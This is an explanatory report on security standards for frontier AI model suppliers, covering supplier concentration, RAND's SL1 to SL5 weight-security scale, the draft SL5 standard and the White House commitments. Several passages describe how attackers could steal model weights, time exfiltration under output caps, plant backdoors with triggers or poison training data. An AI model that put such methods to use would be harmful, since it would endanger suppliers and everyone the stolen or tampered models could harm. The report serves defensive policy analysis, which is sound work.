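# Security standards for frontier AI model suppliers and the risks of supplier concentration

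## Suppliers, standards and concentration explained

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The few companies that develop such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell access to them. Banks, hospitals, software firms and government departments then build products and internal processes on these models. The companies that develop and provide the models are called suppliers, and the organisations that build on them are called deployers. Most of the rules for how suppliers secure their models and systems are voluntary. Whether voluntary rules are enough depends partly on how easily deployers could manage without their supplier, so it is hard to discuss suppliers' security without also discussing the structure of their market.

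### From the chip to the customer

A bank might want a tool on its website to answer customers' questions, and such purchases are increasingly common. Ramp handles card payments and bills for American businesses. Ara Kharazian, an economist there, found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) that customer-service teams accounted for 13.3 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026, up from 0.8 per cent in June.

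The bank will probably buy the tool from a software vendor. When a customer asks why a card payment failed, the vendor's software adds its own instructions and the relevant pages of the bank's rules, then sends it all to a frontier model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The model often runs in the data centres of a cloud provider, a firm that hosts models for the companies that develop them. Google both develops and hosts models. The answer returns by the same route. The bank has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the supplier or the cloud provider, so the bank may have no contract with the company whose model answers its customers' questions.

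The choice of suppliers is much narrower further up the chain, in chip production. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. A failure at either company would affect AI services gradually, because data centres could keep using the chips they already have. By contrast, if a model supplier's service stops, a bank's tool that relies on it stops at the same time.

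Real supply chains are more complicated than this one. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace the links among some 4,500 organisations. It describes a network with loops, in which one company can be both another's customer and its investor.

The most valuable object in the chain is the file that holds the model weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who copies it can run the model without the supplier. Some companies publish their weights, and anyone may download and run these open-weight models. The bank's vendor could therefore run one on its own computers instead of using a supplier's service, but it would have to pay to run the model and would usually give up some capability.

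### Three kinds of security

Security engineers divide their subject into confidentiality, integrity and availability. A supplier can do well on one and badly on another.

Confidentiality means keeping private information from outsiders. For a supplier, this covers both customers' data and the model's weights. Theft of the bank's customer conversations harms the bank and its customers. Theft of the weights leaves the bank's tool working as before, but harms whoever the thieves then use the model against, because a stolen copy runs without the supplier's monitoring. The bank cannot check either kind of protection itself, because it cannot inspect the supplier's network and copying leaves the original in place. It has to rely on its contract, the supplier's word and any reports from outside auditors.

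Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the model or the software around it. A deployer can check this to some extent. The bank could ask the model a few hundred questions with known good answers every morning, which would probably reveal a crude alteration. But suppliers also update their models for good reasons, so a change in the answers is only weak evidence of tampering. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker hides in a model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The morning test would miss it unless one of the questions happened to contain the trigger.

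Availability means that the service keeps running and the deployer keeps its access. The bank can measure this to the second, but it cannot see beforehand how much spare capacity the supplier has, or how the supplier would respond to a commercial dispute or a government order to cut customers off.

Customers tend to press suppliers for uptime because they can observe it. Theft of a model's weights does almost no direct harm to the ordinary customer, and no customer can verify the defences against it, so commercial pressure is weakest on weight security and an outside standard can add the most there. Security and uptime can also conflict, because keeping the weights in fewer places makes them harder to steal but leaves less spare capacity when a data centre fails.

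### How concentrated the supply is

Supplier concentration is the dependence of many deployers on a few suppliers. Competition authorities usually measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). One takes each firm's market share in per cent, squares it, and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred firms with 1 per cent each score 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. In the example, that number is 3.3 rather than four because squaring gives the larger firms extra weight. The smallest firm adds only 100 points, so omitting very small competitors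 changes the index little.

American authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. The threshold was 1,800 before 2010 and 2,500 from 2010 until December 2023, when the authorities returned it to 1,800, according to *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on concentration in crypto tokens.

The most recent figures for model suppliers come from Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that invests in Anthropic. *2026* (2026), its annual study of business spending on AI, gives Anthropic 55 per cent of what companies spend on API access to models, OpenAI 31 per cent and Google 9 per cent. Those three shares alone produce a concentration index of about 4,070. The previous year's shares, 40, 27 and 21 per cent, give about 2,770.

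Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a rival venture-capital firm and an investor in OpenAI, ranked OpenAI first in its own, older survey. The survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI's share of companies' spending on models at about 56 per cent. It covered only 100 chief information officers of large companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

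Sources without a stake in either company use other measures. Akimitsu used traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices, covers the market for running language models. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported a survey by the news site VentureBeat on which company's platform businesses mainly use to build AI agents. These are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. The table lists these sources' figures alongside the investors' figures, with "at least" marking an index calculated from only the leading shares.

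| Source | What it counts | Leading shares | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, November 2026 | Business spending on API access | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | at least 4,070 |
| a16z | Large companies' spending on models | OpenAI 56% | at least 3,140 |
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, early 2026 | Market for running language models | OpenAI 34%, DeepSeek 13% | 2,086 |
| Marshall, August 2026 | Main agent platform, 162 businesses | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | at least 1,770 |
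| Akimitsu, July 2026 | Usage on OpenRouter | Largest provider 19% | at least 1,150 |
| Cen and colleagues, 2022 to 2026 | Publicly documented business links concerning models | not given | 360 |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Businesses that paid the supplier anything | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% | none, as shares overlap |

Much of the spread comes from what each source counts. Cen and colleagues count relationships, so a small contract weighs as much as a huge one, and they expect that revenue shares would give a higher figure. OpenRouter's users have chosen a service built for switching, and in July 2026 about two thirds of their activity went to Chinese open-weight models. Business spending looks quite different. Menlo found that open-source models had 19 per cent of usage but 4 per cent of spending. Spending is probably the better guide to dependence, since companies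 pay the leading suppliers' prices mainly for work they think a cheaper model would do worse, which is also the work they would find hardest to move. The two investors disagree about who leads on spending, but both sets of figures put the market far above 1,800.

It is less clear whether concentration is rising or falling. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 three years later, as OpenAI lost its early dominance. The study classes the latest figure as "moderately concentrated", a label that fits the old threshold of 2,500 but not the current one.

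Kharazian's numbers are more encouraging for deployers, because they show that many businesses pay more than one supplier. In the same month, 56.8 per cent of Ramp's businesses paid for some AI product. The shares that paid Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 per cent (44.8 plus 40.6), so at least 28.6 per cent must have paid both, about half of those that paid for any AI product. But a second account is not yet a fallback supplier, meaning a second supplier or an open-weight model kept ready in case the first fails. Marshall found that 69 per cent of the businesses with OpenAI's agent platform among their tools had made it their main one, and an agent built and tested on one company's platform needs new testing, and often rebuilding, before it can run on another's.

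### Hidden concentration

A deployer may depend on one model or cloud without knowing it, through several vendors that appear to be independent. This is hidden concentration. For example, if the bank buys its customer-service tool, fraud alerts, call transcripts and document search from four vendors and spends the same on each, the index for its vendors is 2,500. If all four vendors send their requests to the same model, the index among model suppliers is 10,000.

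Cen and colleagues' data contain links of this kind. IBM rents larger models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need them, and the Chinese company ByteDance got access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. A company that bought from both IBM and Microsoft to spread its risk could end up relying on OpenAI through both.

Banks have met the problem before with ordinary subcontractors, which they call fourth parties. In *Banks grapple with concentration risk from fourth parties*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, Alex Golbin of Citi asks how a bank can be sure it has no unintended subcontracting arrangements. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, lists dependence on outside providers among the AI vulnerabilities that are hardest to monitor, because data are scarce and the arrangements opaque. Even a bank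 that traced all its own vendors would not know how many other banks relied on the same ones. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on British financial regulation, similarly argues that no single firm can fully observe dependence across a whole sector.

### How binding a rule can be

Security rules for suppliers differ in who can act when a supplier breaks them. The weakest rules are only advice, such as the scale from RAND, an American research institute. It rates a supplier's security from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker that security would probably stop, and a supplier can ignore it without breaking any promise.

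A public pledge also puts the supplier's reputation at stake. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe the precautions they will take as their models grow more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that outsiders have assessed compliance with these frameworks only to a limited extent. It also cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

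The next type of standard has outside certification. One example is ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security management. An accredited auditor checks the company and can withhold the certificate, but the supplier still chooses whether to apply and which parts of its business the certificate covers.

Staying uncertified becomes expensive for a supplier once a buyer insists on certification. A government department can refuse to contract with an uncertified supplier, and an insurer can refuse to cover that supplier's customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers treat certain standards as a signal when they assess a customer, and possibly as a minimum requirement for cover. Buyers and insurers can apply this pressure without any change to the text of the standard. But the pressure is weaker when buyers have few alternatives,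 because a buyer that cannot do without a supplier is badly placed to refuse it.

Some standards are set by law, and what a law requires matters as much as whether it is binding. California's SB 53 requires incident reporting and transparency about safety frameworks, but a supplier might meet the duty to publish while protecting its model weights poorly. The EU's AI Act goes further, with safety duties for general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice shows suppliers how to meet those duties, so voluntary and legal standards can overlap. In finance, some authorities can also designate an outside provider as a critical third party and oversee it directly.

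### Two views of concentration

Bengio and colleagues warn that a small number of models now underpins applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Such a model is a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops everything that relies on it. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, add that a faulty model may also keep running. A widely used model with a systematic bias would distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time, while every service appeared to work normally. Trout and colleagues, who write from the insurers' side, attribute more than 80 per cent of deployments to three suppliers. Insurance depends on customers' losses being mostly independent of one another, but with so few suppliers, a single defect could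 produce claims from all customers at once.

The opposing view is that concentration makes the problem manageable. A supervisor can thoroughly inspect five companies but not fifty thousand deployers. Defences against a capable state attacker cost much the same whether a supplier has a thousand customers or a million, so large suppliers can afford protection that small ones cannot. Akimitsu cites research that makes a similar argument about chips, which governments can control partly because so few companies make them. Trout and colleagues themselves want insurers to work with suppliers to monitor customers' safeguards, which is practical only because there are few suppliers.

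Those who fear concentration usually recommend more suppliers, but Bengio and colleagues warn that separately developed models may process information in similar ways and so share vulnerabilities. If so, a second supplier would help during an outage but do much less about correlated errors. Breaking up the supply would also be difficult. The Bank of England's AI Consortium concluded that concentration "arises from underlying characteristics of AI provision", according to Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience*.

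Bengio and colleagues argue that one model may serve so many sectors that neither its developer nor any regulator knows all its uses. They therefore doubt the opposite view's assumption that a supervisor who can reach the suppliers can also see what depends on them. A supervisor also cannot easily threaten to shut down a company that much of the economy relies on. Most importantly, having few companies to inspect helps only if somebody has the right to inspect them and require changes, and under a voluntary standard that right lasts only as long as the supplier consents.

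## Security levels for model weights and the draft SL5 standard

The usual scale for judging how well a supplier protects its model weights runs from SL1 to SL5. It comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in national security.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND started with the attackers, sorting them into five classes by the money, skill and staff behind an operation, from hobbyists up to the most capable states on their highest-priority missions. It then listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine groups. Some are ordinary, such as exploiting a flaw in outdated software or finding a second copy of the weights on a poorly secured machine. Others are specific to AI, such as training an imitation on a model's answers. Several involve no hacking, such as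 bribing an employee or placing an accomplice on the staff.

The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker to use against an average technology company with ordinary defences. In general, defences against a route start at the lowest security level whose class of attacker had a score above 1 for it. Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for one or both of the stronger ones. Only suppliers that aim above SL3 therefore need to defend against those eight.

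| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of measures that first appear here |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Storage of weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
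| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights during use, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no link to the outside, eight layers |

Each level includes everything below it. The definition of SL5 is more cautious than the others, requiring a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the relevant attackers, whereas systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" theirs. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a supplier with excellent network defences still has poor security if it has forgotten about one copy of the weights.

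The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. Above that they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens. An auditor enforcing the scale could therefore say with some confidence that a supplier had missed SL2, but respected experts would always dispute a claim to have reached SL4. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It also wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that the most advanced measures might take about five years to develop and install.

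### Turning SL5 into a standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025, is trying to write the missing standard for the top level. Its first draft, version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026. It drew on a technical group of about 100 people from frontier AI companies, government and data-centre operators. The acknowledgements include Anthropic's deputy head of information security and OpenAI's head of information security, though according to the draft, being named there does not imply endorsement.

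The draft is a set of additions to SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of these controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. One, for example, requires two people to approve certain actions and lets the organisation choose which. For this control, the draft emphasises operations that involve the weights or the keys that protect them, and requires one of the two people to be a specially vetted custodian.

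The draft treats 43 controls in ten families this way. Eleven cover system and communications protection, and nine cover the hardware supply chain. A supplier that met only these 43 would still lack most ordinary security measures. Thiergart and colleagues assume that it will also meet the US government's existing high-security baselines, and this version covers only measures that take years to prepare.

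The design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world. This network contains weight enclaves, smaller sealed networks that hold the weights and the machines that use them. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. Researchers cannot try out code interactively there. Experiments that AI models write and run take place outside the enclaves, in confined machines on the wider SL5 network.

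The preparation covers buildings, chips and people:

- The buildings follow the rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms with secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, shielding stops radio signals from leaking, and nobody may bring in a wireless device.
- The AI chips must be able to refuse access to their memory even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Designers have to build this in before manufacture, so a supplier must negotiate with chip makers years ahead. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short, because they depend on the main processor for part of this protection and the company's threat model excludes physical attacks.
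- Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. The supplier screens them again every 13 months.

A supplier that has all this in place could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is the Task Force's goal for 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, gives the interval as three to six months in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It also expects that without extra effort, SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research. That would be too late for a company on the verge of such automation, which Thiergart and colleagues name as a primary use case for SL5.

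The draft is weakest on oversight, because the supplier's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the buildings. The drafters list whether this self-certification provides real assurance as an open question. ISO/IEC 27001 is stronger here because it at least involves an accredited outsider. The drafters also doubt that private employers can vet staff well enough against a hostile state without government help. They concede that nobody can yet reliably detect training data poisoned by an expert adversary, so they require suppliers to quarantine outside data and fund research.

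NIST is writing its own additions to the same catalogue for AI systems, which will cover model weights among other components. These additions are also voluntary.

SL5 would also do little directly for the deployers in this report. The SL5 network has no publicly accessible parts, so a model inside it could not answer a bank's customers. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they expect the value of the best models to come increasingly from research inside the company. If they are right, a supplier might protect its strongest model at SL5 and the models it sells at a lower level. Uptime would also suffer. RAND expects an SL5 operator to put security well ahead of availability, for instance by forbidding engineers to plug in an outside device to fix an urgent fault.

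### A speed limit on theft

One control in the draft lends itself to arithmetic. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the rate at which data can leave, so that even an attacker who controls every program inside cannot copy the weights quickly. The draft leaves the figure open, because it depends on the size of the model and on the attacker. The time to copy a file is its size divided by the permitted rate:

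t = S / r

If transfers are limited to 1 megabyte a second, copying 2 terabytes of weights takes about 23 days. Over an ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits a second, it would take under half an hour.

The copy takes 23 days only if the thief can use the whole allowance. If legitimate traffic fills 80 per cent of it and the thief uses only the rest to avoid attention, the copy takes about 116 days. The limit only delays the theft, so it is of little use unless somebody is watching the traffic. A supplier that wanted a year's delay would have to cut the rate to about 63 kilobytes a second.

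The margin can also shrink. Engineers routinely store models at lower numerical precision to save memory, and a thief who halves the file this way needs under 12 days. A thief who has broken into two enclaves that hold the same model can halve the time again. The limit should therefore reflect the smallest version of the model worth stealing and the number of places that hold it.

The same cap also limits legitimate users. One megabyte a second is roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models produce), enough to serve about 4,000 people at 50 tokens a second each. That might suit a research staff but would be far too little for a public service. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save capacity, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. They also note that the control assumes the model is much larger than the output that has to cross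 the boundary. RAND's experts argued heatedly over limits of this kind. Some called them extremely useful and nearly free, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use, and both may be right about different systems.

The limit on outgoing data does not prevent several kinds of theft and damage. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's approach to the methods behind a model, and point out that a few lines of code or a short conversation can convey some of them. A megabyte holds several hundred pages of text, so a written account of a new training method could be sent out within a second. Their main remedy is to limit how many people know the whole of any method. A rival can also train an imitation on a model's answers, which leave through the permitted channel. Nor does the limit stop an attacker from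 sending a backdoor in. And because the draft allows large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives, the guards at the door matter as much as the hardware.

### What suppliers promise

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven included measures to protect model weights, and eight included conditions under which the company would halt development.

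Anthropic's promises have changed the most. Its first policy, in 2023, relied on if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain capability threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will maintain or improve its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3, and pursue a set of security projects. SL4 appears only among the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

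ASL-3 is Anthropic's own category and is not equivalent to RAND's SL3. Anthropic (2026) states that it excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. SL3 covers insiders, so ASL-3 probably falls somewhat short of it on that point. For AI that could automate research, Anthropic recommends security at roughly SL4 for the industry, while the SL5 Task Force wants SL5.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also refers to RAND's levels. It recommends about SL2 for its lower capability thresholds and about SL4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. The company presents these as recommendations for the whole industry, and its own adoption may depend on what others do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. It requires security controls for models that reach High but does not specify which attackers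 the controls should stop, and in the 2025 version OpenAI put off defining the security standard for Critical. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without them, as long as OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor.

Meta and xAI are harder to place on the scale. In its 2025 framework, Meta promises to stop development of a model that reaches its critical threshold and to guard it against theft, but only as far as this is technically feasible and commercially practicable. In its 2025 framework, xAI claimed enough security to stop a motivated non-state thief, which would be around SL3. xAI was not among the companies for which METR found conditions for halting development.

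Outsiders estimate that suppliers have achieved slightly less than they promised. Thiergart, who leads work on the SL5 draft, said in a talk, *Security*, that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. She stressed that no company says this publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the companies at roughly SL3 despite a run of security lapses at Anthropic that spring. It also credits Anthropic with a list of approved programs and a cap on outgoing data, both of which lean towards SL4, though software on the network enforces the cap and SL4 would require hardware. No independent auditor has published a rating against RAND's scale that could settle the matter.

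### Would any supplier pay for SL5 alone?

The usual argument against adopting SL5 alone is that it slows research, so rivals who skip it pull ahead and every developer waits for the others. Anthropic gives nearly the same reasoning for its change of policy, arguing that if one developer stops to improve its safety while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

A crude calculation shows when the argument holds. Suppose a supplier is L months ahead of a would-be thief, the chance of theft within a year is p, and SL5 would prevent it but slow research by a fraction s. Theft costs the supplier at most its lead, so the expected loss is pL months. SL5 costs 12s months of progress a year. On this reckoning SL5 is worthwhile only if

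pL > 12s

With an even chance of theft, a supplier with a three-month lead has to keep the slowdown below 12.5 per cent, while one with a twelve-month lead could accept up to 50 per cent. The motive to adopt security measures is therefore weaker in a closer race. RAND's experts gave very different estimates of how much such measures reduce productivity, and nobody can say with confidence whether a real supplier's slowdown would stay within its limit.

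The calculation leaves out the harm that stolen weights do to everyone else, since the supplier does not bear most of it. This is the best reason to have a rule rather than just advice. A common rule would also put a supplier at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone, because if all the leading suppliers slowed down by the same amount, none would lose ground to another.

But there are three reasons to doubt that cost alone explains the inaction. First, preparing for SL5 slows a supplier much less than operating under it. Buildings, chip contracts and vetting cost money, but the slowdown begins only when the supplier switches over. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so lack of money is probably not the obstacle. Second, a company close to automating its own research has more to lose from theft, so its own motive for security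 grows along with the public danger. Third, suppliers already adopt some security measures without any agreement. Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections in place on its own, and it aims in its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements by July 2027.

The roadmap also shows the limits of what one company can do alone. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research from May to the end of September so that the same people could work on general hardening. It added that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks, on which the whole SL5 draft depends, are feasible within one or two years. Anthropic also thinks it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as early as 2027, months before its hardening deadline.

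This doubt is as much about engineering as about commerce, and an agreement among suppliers would not remove it. An agreement would also be hard to trust, because neither rivals nor customers can inspect a supplier's security. Anthropic promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, but admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

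*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a less burdensome first step, in which suppliers would apply security strong enough to withstand SL4's attackers only to internal models that pose more risk than anything they sell, such as versions without safeguards. Fewer people work with those models, so the restrictions would affect fewer staff. The essay also recommends asking staff which restrictions they would accept, which is sensible because many of the SL5 measures govern how people work each day.

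### Whether the standard would shut out newcomers

A costly standard can protect the companies that already meet it from competition. Suppose SL5 costs $500 million a year regardless of the number of customers. A supplier with $20 billion in revenue would spend 2.5 per cent of it on SL5, while a newcomer with $1 billion would spend half. The newcomer would also have less influence over chip designs, because chip makers listen to their largest buyers, and Thiergart and colleagues expect such influence to require years of advance work. Some of the best equipment and vetting may require help from the US government, which a foreign or little-known company would find harder to get. Security staff at the largest suppliers helped to shape the draft, so it is reasonable to suspect that it suits those companies, though nothing in the text confirms this.

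The objection is weaker if the duties depend on capability. The SL5 draft covers only models above a threshold that the supplier sets, and RAND leaves it to others to decide which models need which level. A small company with an ordinary model would have no duties. Anthropic also wants any outside body that reviews safety arguments to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. But weight security rules should not exempt companies based on size alone, because a company's size doesn't matter to a thief. Cloud providers could also build SL5 facilities and rent them to several newcomers, which would lower the cost of entry but give those newcomers a shared point of failure.

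Open-weight models are a harder case because a duty to keep weights secret would amount to a ban on publishing any model it covered. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most of the known frontier models from China are open-weight, so a rule that bound only Western suppliers would leave those models available to everyone, including attackers. A rule that bound every supplier would take away the only kind of fallback that deployers can run without anyone's permission.

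## The White House commitments of 2023 and 2026

The White House has twice asked suppliers for a public promise, which is firmer than RAND's advice. Sixteen companies made one under President Biden from 2023 onwards, and six signed a different one with President Trump in September 2026. Between the two, Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary government test for new models.

### Eight promises

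In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House presented the commitments as a bridge to government action, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered the same ground. They promised to:

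1. test their systems before release, partly with independent experts
2. share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers
3. invest in protecting their model weights
4. help outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
5. develop ways for users to tell when AI has generated something
6. report publicly on what their systems can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for
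7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The companies promised to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". This committed them to spend money, but not to reach any particular result. The promise did not specify which attackers the safeguards should stop, so a company with defences at SL1 could have kept it by improving them slightly. RAND published its full scale of security levels only in 2024, so the drafters had no common measure to refer to. The companies also agreed that they should release weights only on purpose and after considering the security risks. None of the eight promises concerns uptime or notice before a supplier withdraws a model.

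The July version also applied only to models more powerful than every model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it covered nothing that customers could use that summer. In September the White House extended it to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best one. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the companies' commitments.

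### Scoring the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They turned 30 phrases from the commitments into yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

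The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3 per cent.

Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on it. It had three indicators, covering cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who has access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and Amazon and Google earned one each, which makes eight points out of a possible 48. (One passage of the paper gives the average as 22.9 per cent, which does not fit these scores.)

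All eight points for weight security went to the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Those six earned 44 per cent of the points available to them, and the other ten companies earned none. The gap exists partly because the commitments asked the same thing of very different businesses. Some signatories hardly develop models and had few weights to protect. Meta, the only Forum member to score zero, was publishing the weights of its main models at the time, so a promise about unreleased weights covered less of its work.

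Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also gives a company with excellent defences a score of zero if it does not describe them. The companies had promised to publish information only under the sixth commitment, and a detailed account of how a supplier guards its weights would help a thief. But at least one company documented each of the three measures, so the others could probably have disclosed something too.

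A good score can also mislead. Anthropic was the only company to document an insider-risk programme, yet in May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its own security standard covered. The point it earned for the programme does not show whom the programme would have stopped. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how secure any supplier was, though they are good evidence of how little an outsider can check.

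The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that suited the commitments. To settle such questions, they recommend that companies report what they have done about each promise, for instance six months after making it. They also want each commitment to specify what evidence would show that a company had kept it.

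### A government test before release

In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave several departments and agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at cyber operations. A model above some threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks, decides which models pass it after consulting other officials.

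The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together to strengthen critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

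The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a supplier plans to open a model to selected hospitals on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have access from 1 September. But 30 days is a maximum and the order sets no minimum, so a supplier that gave access for only a few hours would also comply.

Because the benchmark is classified, a developer cannot tell on its own whether its model is covered. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, advises developers of models with strong cyber skills to expect to have to ask the government. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), warns that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the review periods and the list of partners. But the Congressional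 Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that the government would have gaps in its knowledge if major developers declined to take part.

Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Officials therefore cannot use that section as the legal basis for a licence, but another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Suppliers now know that the government can restrict their models by other means, so they are probably less free to decline the voluntary review than the order's text suggests.

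The benchmark measures how well a model can attack other people's systems, not how well its supplier protects it. Security requirements could still depend on the result, since a stolen model does more harm if it is better at hacking. The SL5 draft leaves each supplier to decide which of its models need the highest security, and a government threshold could replace that choice. Executive Order 14409 doesn't set one. Its only security requirements for frontier models cover how the government handles the access it receives. These requirements matter because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would attract attackers.

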